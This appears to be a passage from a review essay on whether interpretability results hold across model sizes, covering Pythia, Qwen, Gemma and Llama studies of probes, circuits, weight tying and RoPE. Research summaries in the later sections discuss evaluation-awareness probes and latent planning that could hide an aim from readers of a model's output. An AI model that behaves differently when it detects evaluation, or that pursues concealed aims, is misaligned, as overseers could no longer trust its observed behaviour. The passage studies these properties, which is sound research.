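The smaller models in the study had four layers and did not show the rise and fall. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. But they trained the four-layer models on translated short stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the data changed along with the size. A 12-layer model trained on the stories would show which of the two was responsible.

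### Datasets whose value depends on size

The widest test that compares the effects of training data and model size is open-sci-ref, a set of models built for comparing datasets. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.13B, 0.4B, 1.3B and 1.7B parameters on each of nine datasets, using one tokenizer and one training recipe. They trained each of the 36 models on 300 billion tokens and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks.

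Eight of the datasets kept roughly the same rank at every size, although the gaps between them widened as the models grew. The exception was MixtureVitae, which rose from near the bottom at 0.13B to the middle group by 1.7B. It contains less ordinary web text than the others and more mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions.

At 1.7B parameters, the model trained on MixtureVitae averaged 0.56 across eleven benchmarks, against 0.57 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset. Nearly all of the MixtureVitae model's catching up came from two benchmarks, where it scored 0.39 and 0.49 and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 0.26 and 0.21. On the other nine, the FineWeb-Edu model averaged 0.64 and the MixtureVitae model 0.59.

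So the effect of size can depend on the training data, even when every size in a family is trained on the same data. Yang and colleagues mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pretraining at all sizes, which might make some abilities grow faster with size in Qwen2 than in a family trained mostly on web text. A researcher who found a trend in only one of these families would have to consider whether the difference in training data caused it.

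A weak small model can also make scores seem to rise more steeply with model size than they do. EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model from another developer, scored 0.52 on the same benchmarks, below the FineWeb-Edu model of the same size, despite using 13 times as much training compute. The difference in score between it and a larger EuroLLM model would partly reflect how weak the 1.7B model is for its size.

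Nezhurina and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, but they released the weights and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone could run the John-and-Mary task on all 36 models. Comparisons between the two largest sizes, 1.3B and 1.7B, need care because these models have the same number of layers and heads and the same model width, and differ only in the width of their MLP layers.

### Synthetic data on Pythia

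Qwen2's pretraining data also includes text generated by earlier Qwen models, in proportions that Alibaba does not disclose. Du and colleagues studied how synthetic text affects models of different sizes, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, using Pythia models. They fine-tuned each model on a task, used it to generate new training examples without filtering them, and trained again on mixtures with up to 50% synthetic examples. The table gives the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems.

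| Pythia model | No synthetic data | 30% synthetic | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 8.2% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 38% |
| 1.4B | 15.7% | 11.8% | 3.9 | 25% |
| 6.9B | 24.1% | 19.3% | 4.8 | 20% |
| 12B | 28.6% | 24.1% | 4.5 | 16% |

Du and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to synthetic data. The larger models did lose a smaller share of their accuracy, but they lost more percentage points. Each model also seems to have been trained on its own output. The 410M model solved only 8% of the problems, so most of its synthetic solutions were presumably wrong, while the 12B model was trained on better ones. If so, data quality rose with model size, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

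The paper's figures also conflict. For the 6.9B model with 30% synthetic data, one table gives 19.3% accuracy and another gives 23.8%. The second figure would mean a loss of only 0.3 points. The formula for a "safe" share of synthetic data gives about 16% for the 12B model, but the text gives 27%. I would put little weight on the study as evidence about size, and it gives no evidence about internals, which Du and colleagues did not measure.

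### Position encoding and context length

Qwen2 encodes token positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE). A head of size d splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position p, it rotates pair i by the angle p × b^(−2i/d), where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1 and b is a constant called the base frequency. Rotating a query and a key by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

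The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly. Fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and slow pairs separate tokens thousands of positions apart. A larger base slows every pair except the first.

Near the end of Qwen2's pretraining, Yang and colleagues lengthened the training sequences, raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and added many more long documents, so this phase changed the data mixture as well as the context length.

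The advertised context limits mostly don't matter for interpretability, because typical prompts are a few dozen tokens long. Qwen2 reaches 131,072 tokens partly by dividing long inputs into chunks, and when the input fits into one chunk, the method gives exactly the same result as ordinary attention.

The base is different because it affects every prompt. In a head of size 128, 33 of the 64 pairs turn by at least one radian over 100 tokens if the base is 10,000, but only 22 do if it is 1,000,000. Smaller heads also have fewer pairs that turn this far. Qwen2-0.5B has heads of size 64, and at the higher base only 11 of their 32 pairs do. Yang and colleagues describe one base for the whole family, so the base can't explain differences between Qwen2 sizes, but the 0.5B's smaller heads might.

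The closest controlled experiment suggests that the context length used in training has a small effect on ordinary performance. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on 100 billion tokens at three context lengths.

| Context length | RoPE base |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100,000 |
| 8,192 | 500,000 |
| 16,384 | 1,000,000 |

They saw no difference in average benchmark performance, but they changed the context length and the base together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. They also kept the context length fixed throughout each run, whereas Alibaba extended it late. They did not examine circuits or attention patterns, and models with equal scores can still work differently inside, as with grouped-query attention.

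For prompts of a few hundred tokens, I would ignore the context limit and check the base and head size in the configuration files. The limit matters for long inputs. For example, a 50,000-token prompt would exceed the training range of Gemma 3's 1B model, but not that of the 4B, 12B or 27B.

### Reading a model through its output matrix

Tied embeddings affect methods that use the output matrix, whatever the length of the prompt. This matrix has one row for each token, and the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's row. In a tied model, the same row also represents the token at the input.

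The logit lens applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Direct logit attribution applies the same matrix to the output of one head or MLP layer. In the John-and-Mary task, for example, it measures how much a head raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John".

Before the first layer, the residual stream holds only the current token's input vector. In a tied model, that vector is also the token's output vector. A vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with others, so the logit lens will tend to predict the current token again. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the input and output vectors of each token in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal, meaning their dot product is close to zero. In those models, the lens's prediction before the first layer is nearly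 meaningless.

Direct logit attribution has a similar problem. Suppose an early head copies the input vector of "Mary" to the last position. In a tied model, this directly raises the score of "Mary", so the method credits the head. In an untied model, a later layer must first convert the vector to match the output matrix, so the same head gets almost no credit. Qwen2 ties its embeddings at 0.5B and 1.5B but not at 7B, so a mechanism could seem to move to later layers at 7B even if it had not moved. I infer this from how the method works and found no experiment that measured the effect on a circuit.

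In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied models to see whether a tied matrix is more like an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied OLMo-1B matrix was closer to the untied model's output matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.719, than to its input matrix, with 0.525.

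They then used the tuned lens, which adds a trained translation step at each layer before applying the output matrix. The remaining error, in bits, measures how badly the translated state predicts the model's final output. The table gives the error at the input layer.

| Tied / untied pair | Tied | Untied | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, two releases | 9.2 | 7.0 | version of the training data |
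| GPT-Neo-2.7B / Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 7 | separate families, same dataset |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-8B | 25 | 12 | size, possibly training data |

The tied model did worse in all three pairs, and the gap narrowed in later layers. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that tying makes the first layers less effective, but say later layers may compensate.

The Qwen3 figures look unreliable to me. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, guessing evenly among them would normally give an error of at most 17 bits, so a translator with an error of 25 bits has learned very little. Lopardo and colleagues trained the translators for the same number of steps in each pair, and the tied model's translators may have needed more steps. GPT-Neo's error of 17 bits has the same problem, since its limit is just under 16. The OLMo pair, which also matches in size, is the best evidence, and its gap is only about 2 bits.

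Lopardo and colleagues attribute the shared matrix's resemblance to output matrices to the training signal. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B run, about 70% of the gradient (the signal that updates the weights) reached the shared matrix through its output role. To test this explanation, they trained another tied model with the input part of the gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input matrix had risen only from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369.

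If the original proportions held, the input part would have supplied about two thirds of the signal after it was multiplied, yet the matrix still looked more like an output matrix. The imbalance therefore seems to explain only a little of the resemblance. Each condition had only one run, so the small shifts could also be noise.

Researchers can mostly avoid the problem by using ablations, which let the rest of the model run and so don't depend on reading the middle layers through the output matrix. If they need the logit lens or direct logit attribution, they can compare Qwen2-0.5B with 1.5B, or 7B with 72B. Any change between 1.5B and 7B might come from the switch from shared to separate embeddings rather than from size. In Qwen3 the switch comes between 4B and 8B.

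Testing the effect of tying alone would take one more training run. Lopardo and colleagues already trained an OLMo-1B with tied embeddings for 10,000 steps. An untied copy, trained on the same data with the same settings, would show how much tying changes these methods' results.

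## Published comparisons across sizes of one family

Researchers often choose a single family because they want everything except size to stay the same. Shbita, Ahmed and DeLuca (2025) give this reason in *MermaidSeqBench*, which tests how well models turn a written description into a sequence diagram, a drawing of the messages that the parts of a program send one another. They noted that comparing families mixes the effects of design with the effects of size, so they ran seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, "holding architecture constant and varying only scale".

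The architecture does change across those seven models, for example in how many query heads share each key-value head. This probably has little effect on a benchmark that scores finished diagrams. It can have more effect on studies of what happens inside the models, and several well-known ones rely on the same assumption.

### Features that transfer between Gemma 2 sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, asked whether small and large models represent text in similar ways. They ran text through the early layers of one model, converted the residual stream into a second model's format, and let the second model's later layers finish the prediction. The conversion is one matrix multiplication plus a constant, h ↦ hP + b. They trained the small-to-large and large-to-small conversions together, adding a penalty when converting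 up and back down did not return the original activations. If a conversion this simple works, the two models probably organise their information in similar ways.

The table gives the next-token loss for each pair, where lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's late layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's late layers |
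|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues call the stitched models' performance close to that of the originals. This is fair for GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the medium one does as well as the small model alone. But it overstates the results for Gemma 2, where a model that starts in the 2B and finishes in the 9B has a perplexity of about 27, compared with 12 for the 2B and 11 for the 9B.

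The conversions worked better for moving single directions. A steering vector is a direction that researchers strengthen in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues made one for each of several European languages from the average difference between activations on that language and on English, then converted it for use in the other Gemma 2 model. On average, the converted vectors made the model answer in the target language without being prompted to. They worked about as well as vectors made in the model itself for some languages but hardly at all for others.

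Chen and colleagues assume that models of one family were "trained on the same data". That is true of Pythia but may not be true of Gemma 2, because Google has not said whether the 2B and 9B models had the same data mixture. They found that steering vectors transferred better for more frequent languages, so a language whose vectors transferred badly might have made up a different share of each model's training text. The main text also does not mention that the two Gemma models learned from the same 27B teacher.

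Features also transferred between the Pythia models, neither of which had a teacher, and this largely resolves the worry about descent. The shared teacher doesn't seem to have made the Gemma pair unusually similar either, since stitching upwards raised the larger model's loss by 39% in Gemma 2, 27% in Pythia and 11% in GPT-2. This comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues joined the Gemma models about three quarters of the way through and the others at or before the middle. The claim that small and large models share many features, which they tested in three families, therefore still stands.

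Chen and colleagues also compared kinds of features, but only in GPT-2. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently from the small model to the medium one. Features that respond to a topic tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra width for increasingly specific topics. This claim about size would be more convincing if the Pythia pair showed a similar result.

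### Maps of place and time in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether models contain something like a map of the world. They ran about 187,000 names and headlines through Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or the date of a person's death, a work's release or a headline's publication. They scored the probes by R², the share of variation a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect.

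Linear probes worked at every size, and nonlinear probes did little better. The differences between Llama 2 sizes hardly affect this finding about the form of the representation. The evidence that the models use these representations is narrower. In the 7B model, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron at a series of values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

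They also claim that the representations become more accurate with scale. The table gives their R² values for linear probes 60% of the way through each model. The last two columns show the gain per doubling of the parameter count.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | Gain per doubling, 7B to 13B | Gain per doubling, 13B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
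| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.091 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.702 | 0.767 | 0.033 | 0.027 |

Meta used grouped-query attention and a lower learning rate for the 70B but not for the 13B. Gurnee and Tegmark do not mention either change in their main text. But R² also rises on all six datasets between the 7B and the 13B, which are a well-matched pair, so the direction of the trend does not depend on the 70B. The average gain per doubling of model size is slightly smaller from 13B to 70B than from 7B to 13B, so there is no general jump at the 70B either.

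For New York City, by contrast, the gain per doubling is two and a half times as large after the switch as before it. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the largest model has its greatest advantage over the others on this dataset, and suggest that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. The evidence for that extrapolation comes almost entirely from the 70B model, so it is much weaker than the evidence for the general trend.

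The comparison also depends on the metric. Proximity error is the share of places whose predicted position is closer to a given place's true position than that place's own prediction is. On world places it was 0.071 at 7B, 0.068 at 13B and 0.071 at 70B, so the 70B did no better than the 7B by this measure. On the other five datasets the 70B had the lowest error.

Probes on larger models also have more parameters, because the activation vectors are longer (4,096 numbers in the 7B and 8,192 in the 70B). Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that their probes could memorise a good deal and also trained probes on only the main directions of variation in the activations. Researchers could use such probes to compare sizes without giving the larger model a larger probe.

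Gurnee and Tegmark also ran the first experiment on six Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B, and R² again tended to rise with size. This replication is the best reason to believe the trend, because the Pythia models all use the same form of attention and the same dataset. The Llama 2 models did much better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the cause was the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia. Their explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, training data can produce large differences between models of nearly the same size.

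Later work on these datasets does not always compare sizes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a newer kind of probe to release dates and US places, but only in the 7B model.

### Evaluation awareness in Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5

Probe trends don't always repeat across families, as two conflicting studies of evaluation awareness show. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness rises with size in four families, including Gemma 3 and Phi-3, and concludes that size matters more than family. Manek's results for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 contradict that paper.

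In Gemma 2, probe AUROC fell by 0.096 from 2B to 9B and by 0.074 from 9B to 27B. The 2B and 9B models have similar proportions and were distilled from the same teacher, whereas the 27B model was trained from scratch and has a different head size and MLP width. Without the 27B model, the downward trend would remain, but with one step instead of two.

Distillation cannot explain why Gemma 2 falls while Gemma 3 rises, because all four documented Gemma 3 sizes had a teacher, and so did the two Gemma 2 sizes that already show a fall. Other possible explanations include the data, the prompts and how each study chose its probes.

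Manek also measured Qwen2.5 at 32B and found an AUROC of 0.730, lower than at 3B or 14B and only slightly higher than at 0.5B. He interprets the results as a reorganisation, in which the depth of the signal and its expression in behaviour both change with size in ways that depend on the family. This interpretation describes the measurements well but does not identify a cause.

The conflict became apparent because both studies tested more than one family. If Manek had studied only Gemma 2, he could have reported that evaluation awareness declines with size, and the matched 2B and 9B models would have supported that conclusion. A well-matched pair can rule out some confounds within a family, but the result may still apply only to that family.

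### When a truth direction appears in Llama 2

A threshold claim depends on which two sizes the change falls between. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, claim that linear representations of truth "emerge with scale" in Llama 2. They recorded the residual stream for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They took each recording over the closing punctuation mark, where earlier experiments suggested that the model stores information about the whole statement.

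They plotted the activations along the directions in which these varied most, and the three sizes looked different in kind:

- In the 7B, statements about which number is larger grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13B, true statements separated from false ones. However, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements.
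- In the 70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models represent surface characteristics and larger ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. Their probes also generalised better to new kinds of statement in the 13B and 70B models than in the 7B.

The shift from representing surface features to distinguishing true from false happens between the 7B and 13B models. These have the same attention and learning rate, so neither can explain the shift. The shift from opposite truth directions to a common one happens between the 13B and 70B models, where size, attention and learning rate all change. The evidence that a truth representation appears with size is therefore stronger than the evidence that it becomes more general with size.

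Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. They tested several probing methods this way in the 13B and 70B. The table averages their results over the four sets of true and false statements on which they trained the probes.

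| Probe | 13B, false to true | 70B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Difference between the averages | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two classes. The other method, the difference between averages, takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. With logistic regression, the effect is about three times as large in the 70B as in the 13B. With the difference between averages, it barely changes in one direction and rises by about a fifth in the other. Using only logistic regression would therefore make the gain from 13B to 70B look much larger than it does with the better method. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression can tilt away from the true direction when another feature overlaps with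 it, so the 13B may have had a usable truth direction that logistic regression located poorly.

They acknowledge that their results might not apply outside Llama 2, but they don't list the change in attention mechanism as a limitation. They do note that the 70B stores summaries over punctuation in a more context-dependent way than the smaller models do. Attention heads carry that information to the punctuation mark, so grouped-query attention could be involved, though this is speculation and size is just as plausible an explanation.

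### Latent planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined whether models plan ahead without writing the plan down. A model that could do this well might pursue an aim that nobody reading its output would notice. The authors call something latent planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context in which it fits (backward planning).

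The study's simplest task is completing "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely next words are "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The study tested Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B, with the 32B in behavioural tests only. When "a" was right, every size chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a", even when "an" was right. Accuracy on "an" then rose smoothly through the middle sizes and passed 80% at 14B.

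To see how the models did this, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a model's MLP layers with sparse features. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance, including at 4B and 8B. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded, while the 14B model had many in both cases.

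Hanna and Ameisen say that planning ability increases with scale, with simple planning emerging at 4B to 8B and consistent success only at 14B and above. Since performance rises smoothly through the middle sizes, the 14B threshold partly reflects the level of success they required. The planning features in the 4B and 8B models support this interpretation, because they suggest that a similar mechanism exists before the model can use it reliably.

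Another task includes a better control for general ability than most studies do. A model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and must choose "is" because one dog remains. Models below 14B could work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog", so their failure was not due to subtraction.

The differences between sizes that could affect these results are less visible. Qwen3 ties its embeddings at 4B but not at 8B, and the automatic search for planning features relies partly on the output matrix. The search counts an active feature if the feature raises the score of the planned word, or if the word is common in the texts that activate the feature most. In a tied model, a feature that merely carries the word's input vector would also raise the word's score, so the search would tend to find more planning features in the small models. It found fewer, so tying probably did not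 create the trend. Tying also can't explain the 14B threshold, because the 8B and 14B models both have separate embeddings.

Post-training is a more serious possibility. Hanna and Ameisen used instruction-tuned models for their main experiments. They suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs might create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own earlier output. If they are right, a planning threshold could appear because a developer post-trained its larger models differently, even if size had no effect. Their appendices include experiments on base models, which are the right place to check for this.

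Planning over longer distances was weak at every size. The researchers gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets and asked for the second lines. The 14B produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound, the 8B and 14B switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the new lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did, so the researchers found no strong backward planning. Some features in the larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", before the last word.

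Hanna and Ameisen deliberately studied one family, Qwen3, to focus on scale. They say comparisons between families would be valuable, but they lacked transcoders for similarly capable models in other families. Until someone makes that comparison, there is good evidence that planning features exist, and evidence within Qwen3 that they grow with size, but not enough evidence to apply the 14B threshold to other families.

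### The step from 3B to 7B in Qwen2.5

Shbita and colleagues used two large language models to judge each diagram for correct syntax, logic, completeness and three other qualities. They found the largest gains between 3B and 7B and called this a significant capability threshold. Above 7B, the trend depended on the judge. DeepSeek-V3 scored the 14B model slightly below the 7B on several criteria, while GPT-OSS's scores rose more steadily.

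Two studies of different properties found abrupt changes at the same step in size. Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation direction became usable at that step, and Manek's evaluation-awareness probes had their sharpest fall in the family.

The parameter count grows by a factor of about 2.3 between these models, which is no larger than some other steps in Qwen2.5. The three abrupt changes at this step could be a coincidence, or something besides size could change there. Qwen2 switches from tied to separate embeddings between 1.5B and 7B, and if Qwen2.5 does the same, the switch is either at this step or just below it. But tied embeddings are unlikely to make a model much worse at drawing diagrams. A difference in training data could affect all three results, but the published evidence does not show one.

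Aamir and Bin Adil's Llama results are a useful check because the differences other than size between models are not the same in Llama as in Qwen2.5. A jump at 7B or 8B in both families would be hard to explain by embeddings in one and pruning in the other. Only Qwen2.5 shows the jump, so for now it is best described as a property of that family.

### Comparisons repeated across several families

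Test accuracy has the most broadly supported size trend. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 image-capable, open-weight models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, including vocabulary, arithmetic and mentally rotating a shape. The models included several sizes each of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, InternVL 3.5 and SmolVLM 2. Larger models were more accurate, and the trend held broadly within families as well as between them. Mental rotation was the exception, because nearly all the models were guessing.

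Tan and colleagues plot accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count, but Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts model, the 26B-A4B, has two possible parameter counts. Using its 3.8 billion active parameters instead of all 26 billion would move it by 0.8 on the axis, where E2B and the 31B are only about 1.1 apart if E2B counts as 2.3 billion. The position of one model cannot overturn a trend that appears in four families, but it could easily change the fitted curve for Gemma 4 alone.

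The SmolVLM 2 models, which have 256 million to 2.2 billion parameters, could not reliably answer in the structured format required of the other models, so Tan and colleagues let them reply with a single letter. In preliminary tests, the researchers also found that more elaborate prompts often helped models with 4 billion or more parameters and hurt smaller ones. They used one simple prompt for the main experiments. An elaborate prompt would have made accuracy appear to rise more steeply with size.

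Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, found that the effect of model size reversed between families. They asked 16 models to interpret 15 short psychotherapy cases, in Spanish, and analysed 7,082 answers. They converted each answer to a vector and calculated its "dissent", which is one minus its average similarity to the other models' answers in the same run. The 16 models included four pairs, each from a single family, and the researchers preregistered the comparison within pairs as exploratory, with no predicted direction.

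| Pair, smaller model first | Model with more dissent | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | smaller | 0.0070 | 0.0058 to 0.0082 |
| Ministral 14B and Mistral Large | smaller | 0.0120 | 0.0107 to 0.0133 |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | larger | 0.0024 | 0.0016 to 0.0033 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | larger | 0.0061 | 0.0048 to 0.0073 |

Every interval excludes zero, so the two models in each pair differ. The differences are small compared with the range across the full panel, where average dissent ran from 0.082 to 0.118. Vega-Barbas and colleagues describe the result as an observation about these four pairs, decline to calculate an average effect of size, and advise measuring a model's behaviour rather than inferring it from its label.

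These comparisons treat the differences within pairs as differences of scale, but in the Gemma 4 pair of 26B and 31B, only the 26B is a mixture-of-experts model. Claude models are closed, so outsiders cannot check what else differs between Haiku and Sonnet.

Dissent also depends on the rest of the panel. In an earlier experiment with three models on the same cases, GPT-4o gave the most divergent answer in 67% of runs, compared with 20% in the panel of 16. A different panel might also reverse the sign of a small difference such as Gemma 4's. The measure describes the text that models write and is not direct evidence about their internals.

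Because the study tested only two sizes per family, it also cannot show whether a difference would continue in the same direction at a third. In Manek's results for Qwen2.5, evaluation awareness is higher at 3B than at 0.5B, lower at 7B than at 3B, and higher at 14B than at 7B. A researcher who tested only two of these sizes could therefore have reported either a rise or a fall, depending on the pair.

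## Model suites trained for controlled comparison

Pythia avoids many of the problems with commercial families because EleutherAI trained every size for research and published its training methods. Researchers have also used it to measure how much two models of the same size differ by chance, which is impossible with a family that has only one public model per size.

### What Pythia holds fixed

Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, for 143,000 updates of about 2.1 million tokens each. They trained every model on the same batches in the same order, so after any given number of updates the 70M and 12B models had seen the same text. All eight use the same tokenizer, sequences of 2,048 tokens and untied embeddings. The team left the embeddings untied because earlier work suggested that this makes models easier to interpret.

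For each model, the team released 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. One was saved before the first update, ten during the first 512 updates, and the rest at every 1,000th update. The team also released a tool that reproduces any training batch, so a researcher can see which data a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

The team then trained the whole suite again on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. This version has only 207 billion tokens, so training took about one and a half passes through it to reach the same 300 billion. The models' benchmark scores hardly changed. Researchers can use this second suite to check whether a size trend holds after a modest change in the data.

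Older sets of models are less consistent. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers commonly treat the GPT-Neo models as one suite, although the models differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data. When a training run broke down in BLOOM, a multilingual family, the developers restarted from an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem. The BLOOM sizes were therefore trained on slightly different text, and no document records the differences.

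### What still changes with size

Pythia's parameter counts imply that attention makes up a third of each layer's parameters at every size, unlike in Gemma 2. The number of layers and the way each layer divides into heads vary much less regularly with size. The table combines figures from Biderman and colleagues with head sizes from a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software.

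| Pythia model | Layers | Model width | Heads per layer | Head size | Heads in the whole model | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
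| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 1B model is the exception in the Pythia suite. It has a third as many heads in total as the 410M, and each is four times as large. Ablating one head removes an eighth of a layer's attention in the 1B and a sixteenth in the 410M, so the 1B could look more sensitive to ablation for that reason alone. Pythia applies rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, which gives 8 rotating pairs per head in the 410M and 32 in the 1B. The 1B also used a different number format in training, because in the format used for the others its loss jumped late in the run and did not recover.

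Two pairs are much better matched. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, and so do the 2.8B and 6.9B. Within each pair, the larger model is wider, has larger heads and was trained with a slightly lower learning rate.

The size ratio between two models depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. The 12B model is 168 times as large as the 70M by total parameters but about 600 times as large by non-embedding parameters, because input and output embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the 70M's parameters and about 4% of the 12B's. Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses.

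Irregular model shapes matter most for claims that an effect appears above a certain size, and Biderman and colleagues make such a claim. They gave the models multiplication problems and measured how much better each model did when the numbers were common in the training text than when they were rare. With four worked examples in the prompt, the gap at the end of training was 13 points in the 1B model, 66 in the 2.8B and 76 in the 12B. They conclude that the effect appears at 2.8B and above. But the 2.8B also has twice as many layers as the 1B and four times as many heads per layer, so its shape could be part of the reason.

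### The first release and its replacement

Researchers today use the second version of the suite. In the first version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens and the others used batches of 2 million. The team had not been sure that one batch size would work for all of them.

The learning rate, which normally falls during training, had a subtler inconsistency. The team lowered it to 10% of its starting value for models up to 2.8B, but to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models. This was a confound, because any effect of the difference on the final weights would have looked like a property of models above 2.8B.

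The team retrained all the models to remove both differences. Training all the sizes once takes 136,070 hours on a single A100, a type of Nvidia chip, and the 12B model accounts for more than half of that. The team trained the suite on two versions of the data, both originally and in the retraining, so the four rounds took an estimated 544,280 hours, about half of it for the retraining. The actual total was probably higher, because the estimate assumes that all four rounds took equally long, and the first two lacked a faster way of computing attention that the team adopted later.

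EleutherAI reports in the model card for *Pythia-70M* that retraining made no difference to benchmark performance. This is reassuring for anyone who relied on the first version's scores, but equal scores are weak evidence about the models' internals. Because EleutherAI kept the old models public, a researcher could directly measure the effect of a small training difference by looking for the same circuit in both versions of the 1.4B model, which differ mainly in batch size.

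Older papers may also use different names for the models, because the team counted parameters differently until January 2023. Today's 160M was called 125M, and today's 12B was called 13B. Around the same time, the team discovered that a typo had made one model smaller than intended and replaced that model.

### Circuits at six sizes and throughout training

Because every Pythia model was trained on the same text in the same order, researchers can compare sizes at the same point in training. Tigges and colleagues did this for four tasks: the John-and-Mary task, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a span of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They tested behaviour at all eight sizes and searched for circuits in the six from 70M to 2.8B.

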